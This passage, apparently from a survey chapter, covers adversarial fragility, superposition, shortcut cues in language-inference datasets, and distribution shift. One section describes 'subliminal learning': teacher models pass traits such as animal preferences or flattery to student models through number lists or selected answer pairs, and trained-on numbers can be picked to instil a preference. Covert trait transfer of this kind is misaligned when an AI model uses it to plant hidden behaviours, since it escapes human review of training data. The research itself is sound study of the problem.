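With two dimensions, the overlaps largely determined the form of the attack. But giving every class its own dimension hardly improved robust accuracy. About 20% of the narrowest network's correct answers survived the attack, compared with only 15% of the widest network's. Stevinson and colleagues use the table to show that low capacity alone does not explain fragility. The table also suggests that superposition in the last layers is not the main reason these networks are fragile, since attacks succeed just as well without it. Earlier layers may still contain plenty of superposition, because the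 experiment did not control it there. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition can cause fragility, not that fragility requires it. Shi and colleagues likewise regard its importance in ordinary deep networks as unresolved.

### How the two kinds of compression are related

Low rank can force superposition. If a layer effectively uses only six directions, the directions for ten classes cannot all be perpendicular. Stevinson and colleagues produced this effect by increasing weight decay, without narrowing any layer. The number of directions that held 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the predicted side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This shows that the form of the attacks changed, but it does not show that the networks became easier to fool.

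Layers with the same rank can differ in which overlaps an attacker can use. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents class 1 by the direction (1, 0) and class 2 by (0, 1), so its rank is 2 whatever direction represents class 3. An attack from class 1 to class 2 moves along (−1, 1). This leaves the score of class 3 unchanged if class 3 has the direction (1, 1)/√2, but lowers it strongly if the direction is (1, −1)/√2.

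### What each account implies about data

Natural data may encourage both kinds of compression. Photographs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in thousands, which may lead a network to concentrate its weights. Each photograph also contains only a few of the many things a network can recognise, and superposition seems to need this sparsity. When Bereska and colleagues compressed small networks that reverse or sort short sequences, the networks lost accuracy instead of storing more than about one effective feature per dimension. The researchers suggest that the features in these tasks are active too often to share dimensions.

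The result also depends on how the network is trained, though. Barsbey and colleagues made networks more fragile by changing only a penalty on the weights, and Gorton and Lewis reduced superposition by changing only the training method. Fragility from either source is therefore weak evidence about photographs. At most, superposition suggests that the data contain more useful features than the layer has dimensions, and that few of them occur together.

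This differs from the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a non-robust feature is fragile because of the images themselves. With superposition, removing the wheels from a picture might take a large change, while a small change could reverse the network's reading of "contains wheels", because that reading also responds to hundreds of unrelated features. The same feature would be robust in a network that stored it in its own direction.

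The data can still influence which features overlap, and this may help explain why attacks transfer between networks. In the artificial task, only 5% of attacks transferred between separately trained networks when the inputs were independent. When neighbouring classes tended to be active together, the networks all had nearly the same arrangement of features, and 98% of attacks transferred. Vision transformers trained separately on CIFAR-10 also had similar arrangements of classes, with cats close to dogs. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on millions of ImageNet photographs, it hardly ever confused the ten classes, and the classes were evenly spaced in an order that differed from run to run. The shared arrangement therefore seems to reflect which classes a network confuses, and that depends on its training as well as on the photographs.

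## Evidence from language

Almost all the experiments so far used images, so some of their results may reflect pixels or image networks more than natural data in general. Text offers a second test, because language models also do well on new examples and small edits can also lead them to wrong answers. But text has no equivalent of a change of 8/255 per pixel value, so the comparison with vision is looser.

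### What counts as a small change to a text

In language, tiny changes are possible only in a model's embeddings. An edit to the text itself changes at least one whole character, and the number of edits is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" to "The film was good" reverses its meaning, while "I enjoyed the movie" means much the same as the original sentence but uses almost entirely different words.

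Researchers therefore call a change small if the text keeps its meaning, or at least its correct answer. This replaces a norm with human judgement, and people sometimes disagree about whether two sentences mean the same thing. It also makes the worst case hard to find. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five acceptable synonyms, the sentence has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million, even without changing the word order. No intermediate texts lie between two versions, so an attacker can't follow a gradient smoothly from one to the next. Most tests measure accuracy on a fixed set of rewritten texts, which is a weaker standard than robust accuracy on images.

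Tests on text also look for two opposite failures. A model may change its answer when the meaning stays the same, the counterpart of an adversarial example, or keep its answer when an edit changes the meaning. Several of the best-known tests look for the second, which the usual definition of an adversarial example excludes because a person's judgement changes too. Both failures can arise when a model relies on a cue that usually, but not always, goes with the right answer.

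### Labels that one sentence gives away

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To build two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed paid workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

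In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier to predict whether a premise implies a hypothesis from the hypothesis alone, which should not be enough to tell. The classifier gave the correct label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, while always choosing the most common label would be right about 35% of the time.

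The workers' habits left clues, known as annotation artefacts. Words such as "nobody" and "never" were signs of a contradiction, and so was "sleeping", because a sleeping person is not doing whatever the premise describes. "Cat" was another, probably because many SNLI premises describe photographs of dogs. Workers often wrote an open hypothesis by adding a purpose or a detail, so these sentences tended to be longer. Some habits may have come from the instructions, whose example of an implied sentence contained "animals" and "outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five strongest signs of an implied hypothesis in SNLI.

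Models that read both sentences used these clues too. The best of three leading models was right on 93.4% of the SNLI examples that the one-sentence classifier had labelled correctly, but on only 72.7% of the others. This gap somewhat exaggerates how much the model depended on the clues, because the clues in the second group point to the wrong label, and even a model that gave them little weight would do worse there. A score of 72.7% with three possible labels also shows that the model made real use of the premise.

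The clues predict the labels of new test examples, so a model that learns them generalizes in the narrow sense. But they reflect how workers completed a particular assignment rather than how English expresses implication. Having language models write the sentences does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar clues in data from three language models. One-sentence classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on the other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models' sentences seem to share some patterns that SNLI's do not.

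### Rules that ignore word order

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for cues in the relation between the premise and the hypothesis. They suspected that models follow three rules of thumb. The broadest is that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words, so "The doctors visited the lawyer" would imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". The second is that a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, and the third is that it implies any complete grammatical unit it contains, so "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" would imply "The actor slept".

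These rules fit the training data well. MultiNLI has 2,419 training examples in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and the premise implies the hypothesis in 2,158 of them (89%). In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model could cover those with a second rule, that a missing negation means a contradiction. Together, the two rules could be right on about 95% of these examples.

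To test whether models follow the rules, McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which break a rule. Four models that scored well on MultiNLI's own test set were right less than 10% of the time on most kinds of rule-breaking pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. BERT, the strongest of the four, was never right when the subject and object had swapped places.

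Both the training data and the models contributed to the failures. A network that received each sentence as a grammatical tree did better on some kinds of pair, so MultiNLI must contain some evidence against the rules. Earlier tests had shown that BERT could match verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. It apparently had the necessary information but did not use it for this task, because ignoring the difference so rarely leads to a wrong answer on MultiNLI. Adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the failures less severe.

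Models trained on the same data can learn different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest of 100 models | Highest of 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% |
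| HANS, all pairs that break the word-overlap rule | 5% | 55% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0.0% | 66.2% |

On the standard test, pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the models that did well on the word-overlap pairs and those that failed on them lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

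This is a real case like the invented example at the start, in which two classifiers had the same test scores but only one was fragile. More than one rule fit the MultiNLI training data, and small chance differences in training determined which one each model learned. But the models behaved fairly alike on five of the six main categories in HANS, and none of them handled swapped subjects and objects reliably.

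Leading language models no longer confuse who visited whom, so the low HANS scores apply only to earlier models. But the ambiguity behind those scores extends beyond BERT, because no test set from the same source as the training data can resolve it.

### When is a single word suspect?

Most of these patterns look like obvious mistakes in hindsight, but researchers also need a way to recognise less obvious ones. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a strict standard in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should predict the label at all, because meaning depends on how words combine.

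The phrases "good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. If all four are equally common, each of the words "good", "bad" and "not" appears with a positive label half the time, so only the combination of words determines the label.

Real datasets look different because people do not choose examples evenly. Gardner and colleagues model this as a collector who draws from a balanced source but discards some examples that seem unnatural. Suppose 200 film reviews contain the word "amazing" and half of them are negative, perhaps because they are sarcastic. If the collector discards 20% of the negative ones, 100 positive and 80 negative reviews remain, and "amazing" now goes with a positive label 55.6% of the time. In general, if the collector discards a share r of the negative examples, the figure is

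1 / (2 − r).

Collecting more data in the same way does not remove this bias and only makes it easier to detect. If the word appears n times and a share p̂ of those examples are positive, the usual test statistic is

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n).

With p̂ at 55.6%, z is 1.1 after 100 appearances, which could easily be chance, but 11 after 10,000. SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, so a cautious researcher might require a z of 5 before calling any one of them biased. "Amazing" would reach that threshold after about 2,000 appearances.

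Slight biases can also add up, like the weak clues in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. If a review contained 101 such words, each independently indicating the right label 55.6% of the time, a classifier that took a majority vote among them, ignoring how they combine, would be right about 87% of the time.

Gardner and colleagues found many biased words in SNLI, including ones as ordinary as "for" and "to". They then took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single-word inputs. On average, it gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the word was strongly associated with that label in the data than when it was not. For a model trained on a different inference dataset, the difference was only 2 points.

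By this standard, a pattern can be true and still count as spurious. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, and Gardner and colleagues accept that a program built only to sort reviews should use that correlation. They object to the correlation in data meant to teach or test an understanding of language. The word resembles a non-robust feature in a photograph, because a writer can add it to a scathing review without changing the verdict.

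### Sentence patterns and subject areas

More recent language models can also depend on the grammatical pattern of a sentence, a cue that can't be seen in any single word. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on 21,606 statements of fact from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was neutral, so the only clues to the subject area were the pattern and the names.

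They then tested whether the models could complete the same facts in a sentence pattern from another area. They also varied the wording by substituting synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech, or by paraphrasing the sentence with a different structure. In each cell of the table, the first figure is accuracy with sentences from the fact's own area, and the second is accuracy with sentences from another area.

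| Model size (weights) | Training wording | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% → 42% | 91% → 40% | 90% → 41% | 24% → 25% | 53% → 44% |
| 7 billion | 92% → 51% | 91% → 43% | 90% → 49% | 22% → 27% | 75% → 63% |
| 13 billion | 94% → 40% | 93% → 42% | 93% → 56% | 13% → 24% | 84% → 50% |

With the original wording, using a sentence pattern from the wrong area cut accuracy roughly in half, although the names were the same. Putting antonyms into the familiar pattern hardly affected accuracy, even though they should have changed the sentence's meaning. This is the second kind of failure, in which a model keeps its answer when it should not.

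Larger models were better at recognising a familiar request in new words, but no better at ignoring a misleading pattern. Accuracy on paraphrases from the right area rose from 53% in the smallest model to 84% in the largest. On paraphrases from another area, the largest model scored 50%, below the middle model's 63%.

In this experiment each pattern appeared with only one type of fact, because the researchers built the data that way. The evidence that models learn such links from ordinary training data is weaker. Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on sentiment classification. When they replaced words with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with patterns from the task's area and 48% with others, GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama-4-Maverick showed no drop. But they assigned a pattern to the task's area if the model being tested had answered correctly with the original wording,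 and to another area if it had not. A model that failed on the original prompt will often fail again with synonyms, so part of the drop would appear even in a model that ignored grammar.

Shaib and colleagues could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these tasks, and they did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Their results show that a language model can learn this kind of shortcut, but not how often today's leading models make such errors.

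### Traits that pass through numbers

All the cues so far are visible in the text to anyone who compares enough examples. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported something stranger: a language model can acquire a trait from text that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for testing subliminal learning. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except properly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies and ask it in various ways to name its favourite animal. The student often names the teacher's favourite. In one test with wolves, the share of answers that mentioned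 wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a teacher's answers to unrelated everyday requests. The student remained far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A control student trained on an ordinary model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

The effect can also be fragile. For the student whose teacher favoured wolves, the share of wolf answers fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues left out the standard opening instruction used in training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that such experiments can't show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or only the concept of the favoured animal.

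Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced much of the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. They compared a teacher's activity with and without the instruction to love an animal and took the average difference, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to a model without the instruction made it produce numbers that passed on the preference. Removing it from an instructed teacher almost eliminated the transfer. The student had learned a closely aligned vector, and reversing that change removed more than half of the trait.

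A vector that makes a model favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it generates, and this effect depends on the model. Blank and colleagues steered Qwen and OLMo, each with its own vector for the same trait. Steering usually made a model better at predicting numbers produced by the same kind of model, but it made OLMo worse at predicting numbers produced by Qwen.

### Why shared starting weights matter

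Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between models that started from different random weights. They proposed a mathematical explanation, which a network with two weights can illustrate. The weights w₁ and w₂ both start at 0. The network has a task output, w₁ + w₂, and an unrelated output, w₁ − 0.5w₂.

Suppose training on the task moves both of the teacher's weights to 1. This also changes its unrelated output from 0 to 0.5, even though that output wasn't trained. The student's weights also start at 0, and it is trained only to match the 0.5. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the unrelated output, ending at w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = −0.2. The student's task output is now 0.2, so it has moved slightly toward the teacher's on a task it was not trained on.

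A different network might have the same unrelated output but a task output of w₂ − w₁. Learning to match the teacher's 0.5 would change its weights in the same way but lower its task output to −0.6. The outcome depends on how much the weights' effects on the two outputs overlap. With identical networks, the same overlap counts twice, once when the teacher's unrelated output changes and once when the student's task output changes, so the result is a square and can't be negative. With different networks, the result is the product of two different overlaps and can have either sign.

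Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the general version. If teacher and student start from the same weights and each takes one small step, the student's task output changes by approximately

η · η_T · M Mᵀ g,

where g is the direction that reduces the teacher's error, η and η_T are the step sizes, and M describes how the two outputs depend on the weights they share. M Mᵀ is the matrix counterpart of a square, so the change never points away from g. With many steps this guarantee is no longer exact.

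In a test of the theory on handwritten digits, a teacher network learned to classify MNIST images. It also had extra outputs that played no part in its training. A student network learned to reproduce only those extra outputs, on images of pure noise, yet it then classified real digits much better than chance. This worked only when the two networks had the same starting weights, and training the student on noise worked better than training it on real images.

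Experiments also suggest that the signal is specific to a particular model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. This made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which is hard to explain if the signal depends on the meaning of words.

Long and Paulo (2026), in the preliminary note *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, needed no teacher. They generated uniformly random numbers and estimated how training on each one would affect a small Llama model's favourite animal. They then trained the model on the numbers but left out of the loss the 27% that most discouraged it from answering "elephant". Its share of elephant answers rose from 17% to 80%, while leaving out a random 27% made almost no difference. The most effective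 numbers differed between models, and even between versions of one model trained from different random weights or with the data in a different order. Because the link between elephants and certain numbers changes with the random start, it is very unlikely to be a fact about language.

### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between models with different starting weights, so shared starting weights are not the whole explanation. They used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, which exist in versions with different starting weights and training data. They counted a run as a clear success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table also shows the median rise in that probability among the successful runs, in percentage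 points.

| What teacher and student share | Pythia, successes | Pythia, median rise | OLMo, successes | OLMo, median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Different training data means the same texts in a different order for Pythia and a different collection of texts for OLMo. Transfer was by far strongest between copies of the same model. In Pythia, shared starting weights mattered much more than shared data order. In OLMo, models that shared a collection of texts showed at least as much transfer as models that shared starting weights, and even models that shared neither showed a little transfer.

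Part of the signal was how often the teacher began a reply with each number. Tang and colleagues preserved these frequencies but otherwise replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers. Between copies of a model, the random sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Models trained on similar texts may form some of the same accidental associations between numbers and words. This could explain the transfer between different models, but Tang and colleagues did not test this.

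In another set of experiments, the student generated the text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token. Transfer between copies of one model was not consistently stronger than transfer between different models. However, the teacher's probabilities included those of animal names, whose meaning is the same for every model. When Tang and colleagues removed the names from a version of the training that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing transferred from a small Pythia model to a larger one, though some transfer remained between copies of the same model.

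*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that does work across models. The method starts with ordinary pairs of better and worse answers and keeps the pairs for which an instruction such as "flatter the user" would most increase a teacher model's preference for the better answer. Training on these pairs made several models more flattering. The answers are in ordinary language, so they can carry patterns of meaning that different models share, which lists of numbers mostly can't.

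Researchers still disagree about what conditions subliminal learning requires. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student model's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Blank and colleagues concluded that it needs an optimizer that scales each weight's updates separately. Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model without a LoRA adapter or that kind of optimizer.

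### Filtered numbers and relabelled images

Subliminal learning resembles the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. In both cases, one model passes something to another through data in which a person sees nothing relevant. But in the relabelling experiment, the second network started from new random weights, and its accuracy on natural photographs showed that the patterns it had learned were not specific to the first network.

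A student that favours owls can't pass a similar test, because no new text could show that favouring owls is correct. Letter counting has correct answers, but the result depended on the model. In *Beyond Owls*, a student built on a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5% after training on the skilled teacher's answers, 9.3% after training on an ordinary model's answers and 9.8% with no training.

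The numbers a teacher model generates have their full effect only on a near copy of the teacher. The closest counterpart in vision is Nakkiran's set of non-transferring adversarial examples. New networks trained on them learned almost nothing about the target classes.

A model's random starting weights are set before it sees any text, so they can't reflect anything about language. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia models, changing only those weights, while keeping the same texts in the same order, reduced the share of clear successes from 97% to 16%. Most of the signal in the numbers must therefore come from how a particular network stores what it has learned. In OLMo, the same kind of change reduced the share only from 86% to 48%, so more of the signal there may come from associations that different models learn from the same text.

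## Predicting behaviour on data unlike the training data

An attacker searches for the change that most harms a particular model. Ordinary distribution shifts happen without regard to any model, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a wildlife camera is moved to another forest. Researchers developed the accounts of fragility to explain attacks, but each account describes what a network learns from its data, so it also implies something about how the network will behave under ordinary shifts.

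If networks are fragile because they use predictive but non-robust features, adversarial training should help with natural shifts that disturb those features. If the cause is simplicity bias, different networks should fail together when the simplest cue stops predicting the label. If the cause is high dimensionality, a natural shift should do much less harm than an attack of the same size, because the shift's direction is unrelated to the model. And if training doesn't constrain a network's behaviour in directions where the training data don't vary, networks should differ most when new data move in those directions.

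### A stable cue and an unstable cue

Suppose a classifier has to separate two equally common classes, +1 and −1, using two cues. The stable cue averages +1 for the first class and −1 for the second, wherever the data come from. The unstable cue averages +2 and −2 in the training data, but +c and −c in new data. Both cues also vary at random, independently, with a standard deviation of 1. If the classifier gives the cues the weights w₁ and w₂ and takes the sign of the total, its accuracy is

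Φ( (w₁ + c·w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. On the training distribution, where c is 2, the most accurate weights are 1 and 2. The table compares them with two other choices.

| Unstable cue in the new data | Correlation with the label | Stable cue only | Equal weights | Weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2, as in training | 0.89 | 84.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
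| c = 1, weaker | 0.71 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| c = 0, uninformative | 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| c = −1, reversed | −0.71 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 32.7% |

The last two classifiers differ by only 0.4 percentage points on an ordinary test set, but by almost 9 points when the unstable cue loses its link to the label and by 17 when the link reverses. The classifier that ignores this cue is by far the worst on the old distribution, but it is the best of the three once c falls below about 0.4.

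A cue's stability is separate from its robustness to attack. A snowy background may predict "wolf" in one collection of photographs. No change of 8/255 per pixel value can turn snow into grass, so the cue is robust, but it fails on photographs of wolves taken in summer. The fine texture of a cat's fur may be the same in every country but easy for an attacker to reverse. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile cues, so it should help under a natural shift only to the extent that those cues are also unstable.

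### Models keep their ranking on new data

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to make the shift as small as possible. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures, using the same image sources and the same instructions for the people who checked the labels. All the models they tested, which came from a decade of research, did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

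The ranking of the models hardly changed, though. On CIFAR-10, a simple formula gives a model's approximate new accuracy in percent:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7.

A model that scored 95% on the old images scores about 87.9% on the new ones, and a model that scored 97% scores about 91.2%. On ImageNet, each extra percentage point on the old images goes with an average of 1.11 points on the new ones. Later models therefore gained more on the new images than on the old ones, whereas they should have gained less if researchers had merely tuned their models to the old test images over the years. Recht and colleagues suggest that scores fell because the new images are slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models almost returned to their original ImageNet scores. The difficulty seems to be specific to machines, since Taori, Dave and colleagues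 (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on both ImageNet test sets.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same regularity under much larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on old data. To make the relation straighter, they converted both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on new data that a straight line accounts for.

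| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A rebuilt test set, ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
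| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, networks without pretraining | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods lie on the same line as deep networks when accuracy on shifted data is plotted against accuracy on the original test set. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moves it along the line but not off it. These learners respond very differently to adversarial attacks, so the loss of accuracy they all share on shifted data probably reflects the images more than the design of the model.

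Miller and colleagues tested networks trained only on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 images. Nothing in their training favoured cues that work only in the original CIFAR-10 collection. They still lost accuracy on the rebuilt test set, but less than networks of similar accuracy trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop therefore comes from cues that networks learn from CIFAR-10, and part from harder images.

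### Why the points fall on a line

Miller and colleagues propose an explanation based on two bell-curve classes with opposite centres. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the standard deviation σ by γ. It also moves each centre by a distance β, in a random direction Δ for one class and in the opposite direction for the other. For a linear classifier with weights θ, it follows that

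Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) · cos(θ, Δ),

where cos(θ, Δ) is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The first term is a straight line that all classifiers share. The second depends on the classifier, but in d dimensions a random direction has a cosine of only about 1/√d with any fixed one.

With α = 0.7, γ = 1, β = σ and 3,072 dimensions, a classifier with an old accuracy of 95% has a new accuracy of about 87.5%, and the random movement of the centres typically changes this by only 0.4 percentage points. If an adversary who knows the weights chooses Δ, the cosine is −1 and accuracy falls to 56%, even though the shift is no larger than the random one. The cosine is larger in magnitude than for a typical random shift by the same factor of √d that separates random noise from an attack in the linear account. This explains how a model can handle natural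 shifts predictably and still be open to attack.

The explanation also implies that the linear fit should fail if a shift changes how much the data vary in different directions. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, but 0.93 when it varied across directions as the photographs do. There are thousands of directions in which photographs hardly vary, so two models can have the same test accuracy but weight these directions very differently, which equal-strength noise exposes. This supports the view that behaviour in off-manifold directions varies between learners, though the theory covers only linear classifiers on normally distributed data.

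### Estimating accuracy without labels

People who use a model on new data rarely have labels for them, so they cannot directly fit the line relating accuracy on the old data to accuracy on the new. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured agreement, the share of inputs to which two networks give the same label, on both old and new data. When the accuracies of many networks lie on a line, so do the agreements between pairs of networks, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. Someone can therefore fit the line to the agreements, which needs no labels, and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old.

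For CIFAR-10.1, the test set that Recht and colleagues built, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on the original test images has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so its estimated accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is Φ(0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205), or 88.6%. The accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 87.9%. The table shows the average error of a refined version of the method, in percentage points.

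| New data | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 3.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 2.1 |
| Later satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | 1.3 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.700 | 0.411 | 5.0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.373 | 0.381 | 5.5 |

In the last two rows, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line closely, so the fitted slopes mean little. A user can see the poor fit from the agreements alone and treat the estimate with suspicion. The method also works with versions of a single network saved at different stages of training, although somewhat less accurately.

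Accuracy and agreement follow the same line only for neural networks. For other methods, such as nearest neighbours and random forests, the two lines differ. The accuracy line therefore seems to reflect the data, while its match with the agreement line seems to reflect something that neural networks have in common. Baek and colleagues leave open what that is.

Agreement cannot reveal an error that all the networks share. In the two-cue example, two copies of the classifier with weights 1 and 2 would agree on every input even if the unstable cue reversed and both were usually wrong. Such shared errors can occur in practice because simplicity bias often leads networks of different designs to rely on the same simple cue. The problem may be greater for foundation models, which learn from broad data before being adapted to a task, because adapted copies of one model share most of their training.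 *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to such models.

Studies of newer models also have to account for the fact that models with higher accuracy on ordinary data tend to have higher accuracy on shifted data. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger image models kept more of their accuracy as the shift gradually increased, but they were also more accurate on ordinary images. With ordinary accuracy held constant, the correlation between size and accuracy after the shift was −0.36 in the one family of models tested this way, so larger size gave no additional protection in that family. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes a similar correction for language models before testing whether those that do well on one unfamiliar test set also do well on another.

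### When better models do worse

The tissue slides come from Camelyon17, a collection of breast-cancer samples used for tumour detection. Hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently. Miller and colleagues trained networks and found that those with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals had between 50% and 95% accuracy on slides from a new one, where guessing would give 50%.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found an inverse relation within this scatter. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks already trained on the slides, for between 1 and 10 passes through the data. As the number of passes varied, accuracy on the familiar hospitals and accuracy on the new one moved in opposite directions for nearly every network. The differences were small, so they also trained 24 last layers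 at a time with a penalty for relying on the same features, which produced a much wider range of classifiers. Across these classifiers, accuracy on the new hospital rose with accuracy on the familiar ones up to a point, then fell.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this reversed relation. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together after a fixed number of passes through the training data, the differences between networks hid the trend within each one. Many researchers also keep only the models with the highest ordinary accuracy, which excludes models that score slightly lower on that measure but do better on unfamiliar data. Teney and colleagues found reversed relations, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets.

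They also prove that such a trade-off can arise in linear regression. In their model, the stable features determine the label up to some noise, while each unstable feature is the label plus noise whose strength depends on where the data come from. If this strength changes enough between the old data and the new, adding another unstable feature lowers the regression's error on the old data and raises it on the new. The two-cue table shows the same pattern, since the most accurate classifier in the first row is the least accurate in the last two.

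Wrong labels can turn a positive relation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on a new one into a negative relation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label, and tested them on images without this link. With correct labels, networks that did better on the old distribution also did better on the new one. The researchers then corrupted each label with 50% probability. The relation became negative among networks that fitted every label, including the wrong ones. It stayed positive, though weaker, among networks that did not fit them all, for example because training stopped early. On coloured handwritten digits, the relation was likewise positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were.

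A network has to use features unrelated to the task to memorise a wrong label. Suppose a linear classifier gives 1,000 such features a weight of 0.01 each, and a shift in the data changes each feature by 0.5. If every change lowers the score, the score falls by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5, enough to reverse a confident answer with a score of 2. With only 100 such features, it falls by 0.5. A larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear experiments, training on more data with some wrong labels raised accuracy on the original distribution but lowered it on the shifted one.

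These results and the theorem of Miller and colleagues rest on different assumptions about the shift. If the 1,000 movements had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically change the score by only 0.16. Sanyal and colleagues assume that a fixed share of the movement goes against the weights. They argue that a shift is very unlikely to be exactly neutral, but a random shift in high dimensions is nearly neutral. The collections with reversed relations mostly have an identifiable cue, such as a hospital's stain or a region's landscape, that the shift changes consistently. Such a shift can harm all the models that use the cue, even if it isn't aimed at any of them.

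### Does resistance to attack help with natural shifts?

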